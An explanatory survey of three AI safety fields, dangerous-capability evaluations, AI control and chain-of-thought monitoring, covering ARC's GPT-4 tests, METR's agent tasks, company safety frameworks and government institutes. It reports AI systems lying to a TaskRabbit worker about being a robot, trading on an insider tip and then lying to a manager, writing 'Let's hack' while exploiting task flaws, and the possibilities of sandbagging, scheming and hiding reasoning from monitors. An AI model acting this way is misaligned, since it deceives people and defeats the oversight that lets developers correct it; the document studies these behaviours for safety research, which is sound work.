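# AI safety subfields that matured unusually fast since 2022: dangerous-capability evaluations, AI control and chain-of-thought monitoring

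## The three subfields and what it means for one to mature

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through the systems' own behaviour. Since 2022, three areas of this research have gone from first papers to company policies or government testing within about two to three years. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack. AI control is research on safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against them. Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring means reading the text a model writes before it answers or acts, usually with the help of another model, to detect misbehaviour.

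All three subfields deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time that can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering a chemistry question and translating a letter. The frontier has no fixed boundary. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold for size or computing power, and notes that the boundary moves with the tools and permissions that developers give to models. A test result therefore applies only to a particular model with a particular set of tools on a particular date, and it quickly becomes outdated.

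Such a model acquires its abilities in training, without developers designing each one, so someone has to look for dangerous abilities afterwards. As Shevlane and colleagues point out, a developer could end up with a model skilled in deception or weapons design without having sought those skills.

### Safety research before 2022

Much of the earlier research addressed worries about machines that did not yet exist, ones with broad abilities and goals of their own. Since nobody could experiment on such machines, many researchers used mathematical models of idealised agents. One question was whether an agent with a fixed objective would let a person switch it off. Shevlane and colleagues cite two 2016 papers on that question, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and by Orseau and Armstrong, and a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues on whether agents tend to seek power.

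Other researchers did test existing systems, but for other harms. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), an essay from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, describes how researchers on fairness and bias had run evaluations for years and by 2018 had proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits. As late as 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text as the usual subjects of testing. They wrote that very few tests addressed harm on the scale that concerned them, which was tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

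### What researchers in each subfield ask

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model could do at worst. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities to look for, including cyber-offence, persuasion, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its local environment and run copies of itself or other AI systems elsewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind turns such a concern into a measurement. Researchers first write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities. They then assemble tasks that serve as proxies for those capabilities, decide at what level misuse becomes plausible, and translate that level into a score. Finally, they try to make the model score as high as it can.

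That last step is elicitation, and it matters because a model that fails when a tester asks it plainly may succeed with better prompts or more attempts. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) list the usual techniques: giving the model extra software and tools, training it further on the task, and taking the best of many attempts. They also point out that a success proves the model has the ability, but a failure never quite proves it doesn't, because a better attempt might have worked.

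A capability evaluation doesn't show whether a model would do harm of its own accord. Researchers test a model's tendencies separately, in what Grey and Segerie call propensity evaluations. As an interim precaution, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or its aims have gone wrong.

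AI control starts from the second of those assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, says that nobody can currently guarantee that a highly capable system will act as people intend. Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They assume that a given model might be scheming and ask whether the safeguards around it would still hold, rather than trying to find out whether it is. Shah and colleagues take this approach from computer security, where a company plans for the untrusted insider, an employee with a badge and a password who may be stealing.

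In a simple control arrangement, a company might have a powerful model write software while a weaker model that the company trusts reads every change and passes suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The powerful model never receives the password to the servers that customers use. To test the arrangement, a red team (people who attack a safeguard to find its faults) plays the part of a hostile model. The UK AI Security Institute explains that the team uses stand-in models and simulated environments. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, describes the aim as getting useful work out of a possibly misaligned model while preventing sabotage. The arrangement has to do both, because switching the model off would prevent sabotage but yield no work.

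The method's weak point is its reliance on the red team. It overestimates safety if a real hostile model would find attacks that the team missed, and testers cannot check this by waiting for such a model to appear. But the method does not require the developer to prove what a model's goals are, which would be harder.

CoT monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the long passage of working that developers train reasoning models to write before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) defines a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads this text along with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or have someone look more closely. The paper cites models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning when they exploited flaws in a task.

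Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model would write down incriminating reasoning. The first is that a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text the model produces. To bring a result from the late layers back to the early ones and work on it further, the model has to write it down. The second reason is that models tend to reason in writing even on problems they could solve without it. The first reason is a stronger basis for safety, because a habit can fade and a serious attack would probably take many steps to plan. But it only shows that some of the reasoning must appear in the text. A model could write down the harmless part and keep the rest in its internal computation, or come to use words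 in a sense that no human reader can follow.

Faithfulness and monitorability are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what influenced the answer. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can predict a given property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. If a model doesn't mention that a hint in the question swayed it, but does write out its plan to delete a log file, its reasoning is unfaithful about the hint, yet a monitor looking for sabotage would still catch the plan.

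The three subfields overlap in practice. If an evaluation shows convincingly that a model cannot mount a cyberattack, the developer has less need of safeguards against that attack. Once the model can, the argument for safety has to rely on safeguards, which may include a CoT monitor. Evaluators also read chains of thought to see whether a model failed a task because of a software bug or noticed that it was being tested. Reviewers still define the field's scope differently. Arb Research, for example, lists control and CoT monitoring among its research agendas but excludes misuse and general capability evaluations.

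### System cards, safety frameworks and safety institutes

System cards and frontier safety frameworks both matter for how these methods spread. A system card is the report a developer publishes on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers now commonly publish their pre-release test results in system cards, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy stating in advance which safeguards each capability level requires. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

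The promises mostly take an if-then form. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the developer will tighten security and monitor use in real time. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a "High" capability level requires safeguards and security controls, while a "Critical" level requires halting further development until specified safeguards are in place. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether the condition has been met, so if a test misses the ability, the promise doesn't take effect.

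Governments have built their own testing bodies, known as safety institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives the institute's purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Five milestones of adoption

Adoption means that companies, governments or the law use a method, whatever its accuracy. Five milestones make it possible to compare one subfield with another:

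1. A first paper or test. Researchers set out the idea in public, or try it on a real model.
2. Dedicated teams and shared tools. People work on the method full-time, and newcomers can reuse software instead of writing their own. ControlArena, a library for control experiments that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in October 2025, is one such tool.
3. Entry into a company framework or system card. A developer commits to the method, or reports what it found. Korbak and colleagues asked for this in July 2025, when they recommended that system cards report on monitorability once credible tests of it existed.
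4. Use by a government body. A safety institute or another public agency applies the method to models itself.
5. A legal duty. A law obliges developers to use the method or to disclose how they do.

The milestones usually come in this order, but they don't have to. A government institute can adopt a method before any company has written it into a policy. Milestones can also be met to different degrees. A company that mentions a test in a system card has done less than one that won't release a model until it passes.

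The legal milestone requires the most careful judgment. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, sets safety requirements for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply, and the practices it covers for the most advanced models include evaluations. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Requiring developers to publish a framework is much looser than requiring them to run a particular test well, since a framework full of weak tests could conceivably comply.

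### Adoption and reliability

Suppose a town requires a smoke alarm in every house. An inspector finds one in each house and reports complete success, but nobody has ever tested the alarms with smoke. Adoption is total, but reliability is unknown. The alarms may all work, or the factory may have left out the sensor. Even a smoke test would only partly establish their reliability, because an alarm that responds to burning paper might miss a smouldering cable.

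An AI safety method is reliable if it gives correct answers in the conditions where people use it. None of the five milestones measures reliability. An Apollo Research essay sketches a path in which adoption follows reliability. Researchers in a nascent field explore and define terms, then develop informal norms. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and is then "ready for law". The essay compares this with aviation, but by its own dates the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 came more than three decades before safety standards backed by statistical analysis, which it places after about 1960. Early adoption therefore doesn't prove that a method fails, and it can fund the research that later makes the method sound. The danger is that, until then, people treat the result of an immature test as settled.

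In January 2024, Apollo Research placed dangerous-capability evaluation near the start of this path, citing a study of openly available models in which small changes in prompt format shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Those models dated from 2023, and later ones may be less sensitive to formatting. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use (called evaluation awareness), and a model that does so may behave differently once deployed. The UK AI Security Institute, which uses these tests itself, considers the science too young for independent evaluators to certify a system as safe.

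Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, also complains that the field lacks tests able to "rule in" serious risks as well as rule them out. This is compatible with Grey and Segerie's view that a test can establish only what a model succeeds at, because passing an easy exercise doesn't show whether the model could help carry out a real attack. A model that fails the exercise after a determined effort to make it succeed probably cannot do the harder real task. Easy tests are therefore most informative while models are weak enough to fail them.

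For control and CoT monitoring, how reliable a method must be also depends on how it is used. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with many false alarms can be worth having when it is easy to discard a suspicious action and let the model try again. If engineers had to read through several hours of logs after every alarm, they would soon ignore the same monitor.

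## 2022 to early 2024: the first tests for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it let more than 50 outside experts probe early versions for dangers. They included a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, which tested whether the model could acquire resources and keep itself running without human help. The team, ARC Evals, later left ARC and became the nonprofit METR, which counts 2023 as its first full year of operation. The results of its GPT-4 test appeared in a system card two months before Shevlane and colleagues published their general case for such testing.

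### ARC's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives a theoretical reason for the test. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so almost any agent with a goal has a reason to seek them. Researchers had argued this for years about idealised agents, but ARC could test a real model by giving it a little money and observing what it did.

OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4, but ARC couldn't fine-tune them (train them further on the tasks) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that this mattered, because the released version could take in more text at once and was sometimes better at solving problems. Weaknesses of that kind had held the earlier versions back.

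A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and returned the results. This let the model execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, running on a rented server with a small sum of money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and making a sensible plan that accounted for the model's own vulnerabilities.

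Another task was to get people to do small jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help. In a now-famous episode, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI warns that it hand-picked the examples in the system card to illustrate particular concerns, so this one doesn't show how often the model would lie or how often a lie would work.

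ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing these things autonomously. It added that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the released model reliably. OpenAI published this caveat when it released the model, before those experiments had been done.

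Other experts tested whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks and weapons, mostly by asking it questions. It could explain some security flaws if the program was short enough for it to read in one go, but it was poor at writing code to exploit them. For weapons, testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours without losing accuracy, but many of its answers were vague or wrong, especially when they asked for multi-step instructions. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and used it to find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound was delivered to the tester's home. OpenAI couldn't tell whether this was a mistake or whether the supplier knew the buyer was a university researcher.

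OpenAI later made the comparison with ordinary research in a controlled experiment, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Within each group, it randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4 for tasks related to creating a biological threat. This kind of experiment measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. ARC's test measured what the model could do without human help, so a model could do badly on one test and still be judged dangerous on the other.

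### Twelve tasks for agents built on GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals also tested Claude, the model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, before its wider release. The team then described its method more fully in a public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They looked for an ability they called "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and coping with unfamiliar obstacles in the real world. They built four agents, each a language model plus software that let it act, and tested them on 12 tasks.

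The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on harder ones. *ARC Evals new report*, the team's announcement of the work on the forum LessWrong, concludes that casual users of GPT-4 or Claude were unlikely to be able to create dangerous autonomous agents. It does not claim to have found the limit of either model's abilities.

The team also found that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version. According to OpenAI, the extra training the released version received was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful. This training apparently also made the model better at working on its own, which is some evidence that the concern about testing only early versions was justified.

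### From threat model to decision

This kind of evaluation has seven parts: a threat model, a capability, tasks, elicitation, scoring, a threshold and a decision. The phishing task shows how they fit together and where each can go wrong.

ARC Evals' threat model was an AI system that spreads on its own, gathering resources, copying itself and improving with no clear upper limit. The team worried that nobody could predict or cap the damage from such a system. Shevlane and colleagues point out that testers cannot anticipate every route to disaster, particularly when a very capable model might find one no human had thought of. If the threat model leaves out a route, good work on the other six parts can't make up for the omission.

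One capability that would help such a system is tricking people into giving up their passwords. To do this from start to finish, an agent has to research its target, design a fake login page, put it online, write a convincing email and send it from a plausible address.

To test this capability, ARC Evals told a GPT-4 agent to obtain a particular student's Harvard login details by email. The student had volunteered to play the victim. The agent had an email account, but the experimenters wouldn't let it send messages to outsiders or put its fake site online. *Managing risks of our own work* explains that when a test called for a human response of this sort, the experimenter simulated it. This protected the public but made the test less realistic, since the agent never had to fool a stranger.

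The next step is elicitation. Grey and Segerie suggest varying the resources and opportunities a model receives, from the bare minimum to everything that might help, to see how its behaviour changes. A bare setup gives some idea of what an ordinary user could achieve, but someone who had stolen the model and had months to work on it would get much further.

Scoring rules can decide the result of an evaluation. In earlier versions of its method, ARC Evals had let experimenters step in to fix small problems. In the 2023 report it allowed no help, so an agent could come very close to finishing and fail because of something trivial. For example, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time, but it might finish nearly every time if a person repaired its occasional mistakes. The strict rule suits a threat model in which the AI system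 acts alone, but it understates the danger from a criminal who uses the agent as an assistant.

In the phishing task, the agents drafted emails and built part of a fake website, but the GPT-4 agent made several serious errors. Under the strict rule, such an attempt is a failure, though someone with a little skill might have found the drafts useful.

The threshold is the result at which the testers would call a model dangerous. An ARC Evals researcher tried to define one in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a draft written in a personal capacity, and asked readers whether the proposed tasks came "neither too early nor too late". Tasks that are too easy flag harmless models as dangerous, but if the tasks are as hard as the real crime, the first model to pass them is already dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend tasks of widely varying difficulty, so that testers can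 see successive generations of models approach the threshold.

In its account of ARC's work on GPT-4, OpenAI gives no score that would have delayed the release, so the test informed readers about the risk but didn't bind the company to anything. Company frameworks, which began to appear later in 2023, were an attempt to commit companies to acting on test results.

### The proposal of May 2023

Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and policy institutes proposed a plan for connecting tests to decisions. Some of them had discussed the topic at events in February 2023. They recommended testing throughout a model's life cycle, starting before the model is built.

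Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller or earlier models to forecast what the new one might be able to do. It would repeat the tests regularly during the run. If the results were worrying, it could pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. The paper advises companies to plan for such interruptions, for instance by having other work ready for the idle computers and by not promising customers a particular model on a particular date.

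The paper acknowledges that forecasts from smaller models can miss abilities that appear only in larger ones, so a developer might find nothing alarming until the large model is finished. Partly for this reason, it also recommends tests before release, followed by a gradual rollout in which more people gain access as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing would continue after release, because users find new ways to apply a model and developers keep updating it. Testing would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as a coding assistant for its own engineers, which might be able to slip flaws into the company's software.

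The paper describes three groups of testers. A developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers can explore questions that the staff have overlooked. Independent auditors would judge whether a model is safe enough to train or release, and in a mature system their approval might be compulsory. Shevlane and colleagues cite ARC Evals as an example of auditing but admit that auditing was underdeveloped. The GPT-4 test supports their assessment, because ARC Evals never saw the final model and so could hardly judge its safety.

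The paper also called for propensity tests, which its authors expected to be harder to build than capability tests. A model might say that it doesn't mind being shut down and still resist when it has a real chance to do so. Testers would need to observe it in many different situations and eventually examine its internal workings. Capability tests were further along. Mary Phuong, one of the paper's authors, was leading work at Google DeepMind on Make-me-say, a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The game gives a clear score for a small act of manipulation, but it doesn't test whether a model can change what someone believes.

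The authors also thought that testing could do harm. Rivals might learn from published results that they were falling behind and be tempted to cut corners. To limit this, a developer could tell competitors about a dangerous ability only after the model had crossed a high threshold, while sharing problems with a model's behaviour promptly. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions checks. Keeping some tests secret would help. But developers who abandon every training method that produces failing models may end up selecting for methods that produce models good at appearing safe, and secret tests wouldn't fully prevent this.

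The paper warned that testing might spread the abilities it looks for, and this appears to have happened at least once. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program for turning language models into agents, told ARC Evals that the GPT-4 system card's description of the group's test had inspired him. ARC Evals thinks a similar project would soon have appeared anyway, and notes that LangChain, another toolkit for building agents, came earlier and independently. Because some reviewers had serious concerns, the group removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses from its 2023 report, although its best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk overall. This left outsiders with less material for checking the results.

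### Can any agent ever do it?

Readers began to challenge the negative results almost at once. One task required an agent to count the dogs in an image. A LessWrong commenter, surprised that the agents had failed, gave ChatGPT a similar problem with no special software. It wrote a script and, after the commenter passed back the error messages, produced reasonable counts. The same person then used a publicly available browsing agent to find the email addresses of two recent recruits at a former employer in about 20 minutes. This was close to another of the 12 tasks, although that task asked for people who had joined within six months, not seven.

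The commenter argued that ARC Evals had asked whether its own agent does the task, when it should have asked "can any agent ever do the thing", given a reasonable number of attempts and some assistance. In the discussion under *ARC Evals new report*, the team replied that it had never claimed GPT-4 couldn't count dogs. It acknowledged that some of its agents had solved that task or come close, and that better agents were almost certainly possible. It also acknowledged that each agent had made only one attempt, at temperature zero, a setting where the model always picks the likeliest next piece of text. But the team insisted that solving parts of a task is different from completing it alone, and the commenter had carried the error messages back and forth by hand.

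The two sides were answering different questions. The report supports a claim about four agents in one test. The number of attempts matters a great deal for the stronger claim that a model cannot do something, and its effect can be calculated.

Suppose an agent attempts a task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. With p at 9.5%, this is 0.905^30, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 9.5%. An agent that succeeds once in 15 attempts on average has roughly a one-in-eight chance of failing all 30. A single failure rules out only rates above 95%, and lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

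So after 30 failures, a tester can say that this agent, under these conditions, probably succeeds in fewer than one attempt in ten, but not that the model "cannot" do the task. That is reassuring enough for some purposes, but a success rate of several per cent would be alarming if the task were to copy a model onto thousands of servers unnoticed.

If the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.95^10). A tester who tries once will most likely see a failure and may conclude that the model can't do the task, while a criminal can simply keep trying. At the 9.5% rate that 30 failures can't rule out, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

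These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue. Someone who receives ten clumsy phishing emails will be more suspicious of the tenth than of the first. Repetition also helps little when an attacker can't tell success from failure, as might happen with a recipe for a dangerous chemical. It helps most when failed attempts do the attacker little harm and success is obvious, as when a program tries to break into a server.

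More attempts also can't make up for a badly built agent. If a faulty tool causes all 30 failures, the results don't show how the agent would perform with a working one. A LessWrong user who built a separate agent for *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* kept adjusting its prompt along the way and estimated the work at two to three hours. The user skipped the last three tasks because success seemed very unlikely and trying them didn't seem worth the time or money. That was sensible for a hobby project, but it means that failure on those tasks was only predicted.

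### How much could better elicitation add?

To answer the objection more fully, the evaluators measured how far extra effort could raise a model's score, then left a safety margin for the effort they hadn't made. The margin has to cover improvements by the developer before the next round of tests, as well as work by outsiders, especially if someone steals the model.

METR (2024) gathered 195 moderately easy tasks, from fixing a server to answering difficult science questions, and ran increasingly sophisticated agents on them. A simple agent using GPT-4 before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions completed 5% of the tasks. The same agent with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 30%. METR then added better prompts, tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that rated eight possible actions at every step so that the agent could take the best one. With all of these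 additions, the agent completed 38%.

OpenAI's training made about as much difference as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Anyone who tested only the raw version would have badly underestimated what the model could do after ordinary further training. METR's own efforts added eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders cannot easily make it much more capable.

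This weakly supports the idea that a moderate margin could be enough. METR didn't have full access to the model and could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service, whereas a thief with the model's files could retrain it freely. The tasks also weren't specifically dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to improve GPT-4 at the kinds of work that matter most for safety. METR itself expected substantial room for improvement. But it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the jump from 5% to 30% may exaggerate what OpenAI's training achieved.

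Elicitation can also lower a model's measured performance. When METR ran versions of two publicly available agent designs, AutoGPT and ReAct, on the same GPT-4 model, both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest agent. A tester who had used only one of them would have made the model look safer without knowing that the agent software caused the weaker results.

A margin based on current techniques may also be too small once techniques improve. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning. Any earlier test without that technique would have underestimated what the same model could do. Evaluators could at least repeat their tests as techniques improved. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly would be harder to deal with. Shevlane and colleagues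 raised that possibility in 2023, when the agents in ARC's tests were still failing for simpler reasons.

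## 2023 to 2026: capability tests enter company policies, government institutes and law

OpenAI released GPT-4 without having said in advance which test result would have stopped the release. Six months later, Anthropic tried to set such limits for its own models in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework, which took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

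### The first frameworks, and one threshold in use

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), including ASL-2 and a stricter ASL-3 for more capable models. When a model reached a stated capability, the company would have to move up a level, and it promised to pause development and deployment if the next level's safeguards weren't ready in time. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had also hoped competitors would copy the policy, and that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act.

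Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The main concern was that a model might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, since a model with that knowledge may still fail to get an amateur through the laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

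Given this uncertainty, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. The most visible were classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what the main model writes, and block dangerous material. Anthropic's October 2024 plan also included vetting customers who needed looser limits, re-examining conversations in more depth afterwards, and quickly fixing any new jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). The security half of ASL-3 was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the files that contain what it learned in training, for example by requiring several people to authorise access to them.

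Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the month it took effect. Under version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May 2025, the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Earlier versions had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it shows that a company can adjust its own requirements just before it has to meet them.

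The safeguards therefore took effect because the tests couldn't rule out the danger, although no one had demonstrated it. This is a sensible use of a weak test when the safeguards are affordable, as Anthropic says these were. Such caution is much harder to maintain if the next level might require the company to stop work.

Anthropic had already found it difficult to follow its own testing rules. In October 2024 it reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. More seriously, some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in writing. The policy had also called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic said that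 current techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, though the problems with elicitation and the safety margin made a model's failure on a test weaker evidence that it lacked the capability.

### Governments build their own testers

In June 2023, the British government department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher. That November, the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where it launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries agreed with the leading AI companies to collaborate on safety evaluations. The United States also announced its own institute that month, as part of the National Institute of Standards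 and Technology (NIST).

Delegates at Bletchley saw demonstrations of what models could do, including one that used METR's phishing task. In another, built by Apollo Research, a model managed a share portfolio for a fictional company in trouble. It received an illegal insider tip and acted on it in 70% of runs, then frequently lied to its manager about what it had known. The AI Safety Institute (2024) acknowledged that it had chosen the demonstrations to illustrate the state of the field and that they were not robust evaluation research. Governments thus committed to testing before there was an established science of how to do it.

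The new institute set out its methods in February 2024. It would test models automatically on large sets of questions, ask experts to probe them, give them tools and tasks as ARC Evals had done, and run controlled experiments to measure how much the models helped people. In an early result, the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute chose which models to test using rough indicators such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the models would be.

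It told companies what it had found but left release decisions to them. It wasn't a regulator and didn't certify any model as safe. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the tests, but this also prevented outside researchers from checking the methods.

The AI Safety Institute grew from about two dozen researchers in February 2024 to more than 30 technical researchers by May. By then it had tested at least one frontier model before release and published Inspect, a free software platform for running evaluations. By its first anniversary in November 2024, it had evaluated 16 models and had counterparts in an international network of ten such bodies. Other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, so new teams no longer had to start by building their own tools.

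A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, connected this work to the company frameworks. Sixteen AI companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models. Governments agreed that frontier models shouldn't have certain capabilities, including helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight, without appropriate safeguards. They didn't agree on the level at which a capability became unacceptable, and months later the UK institute was still working with companies and researchers on specific thresholds.

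The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to make their testing compatible. The American institute then made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said that under these agreements the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies' models. In late 2024 the two institutes published their first joint pre-release tests, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

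The British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the American one became CAISI later that year. The joint work continued, with a strong emphasis on security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on 12 September 2025, describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. NIST says that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements as a result of the institutes' research and evaluations. The benefits of this kind of testing are easier to verify than those of testing whether a model is too dangerous to release, because testers can try the same attack again after the repair.

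In December 2025 the British institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. According to the government's summary, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Safeguards improved too. The time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The government added that the report measured performance in controlled tests, not real-world risk.

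### OpenAI decides which risks to track

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for giving a capability priority: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The three "Tracked Categories", for which OpenAI says it has mature evaluations and continuing safeguards, are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

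Under the revised framework, a model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A "Critical" model therefore needs safeguards during development as well as before release. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

The requirement that a risk be measurable makes practical sense because a company can't tie a safeguard to a test result without a usable test. But it also excludes some worrying abilities from the firm commitments because researchers don't yet know how to test for them. OpenAI put five such areas into a separate group of "Research Categories", for which it is still developing threat models and evaluations. One is autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that ARC Evals had looked for in GPT-4. Another is sandbagging, or deliberate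 underperformance, which could also distort test results in the three tracked areas.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. Shevlane and colleagues had included it among their nine dangerous capabilities in 2023. OpenAI said it would now handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It didn't say in its announcement which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet, so attributing the removal to the difficulty of measurement would be a guess. The new measures restrict what people do with a model after release, and no level of persuasive ability would trigger a safeguard under the framework.

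OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

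Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, made larger changes. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever competitors did. But it dropped the commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It also turned stronger security, designed to stop governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

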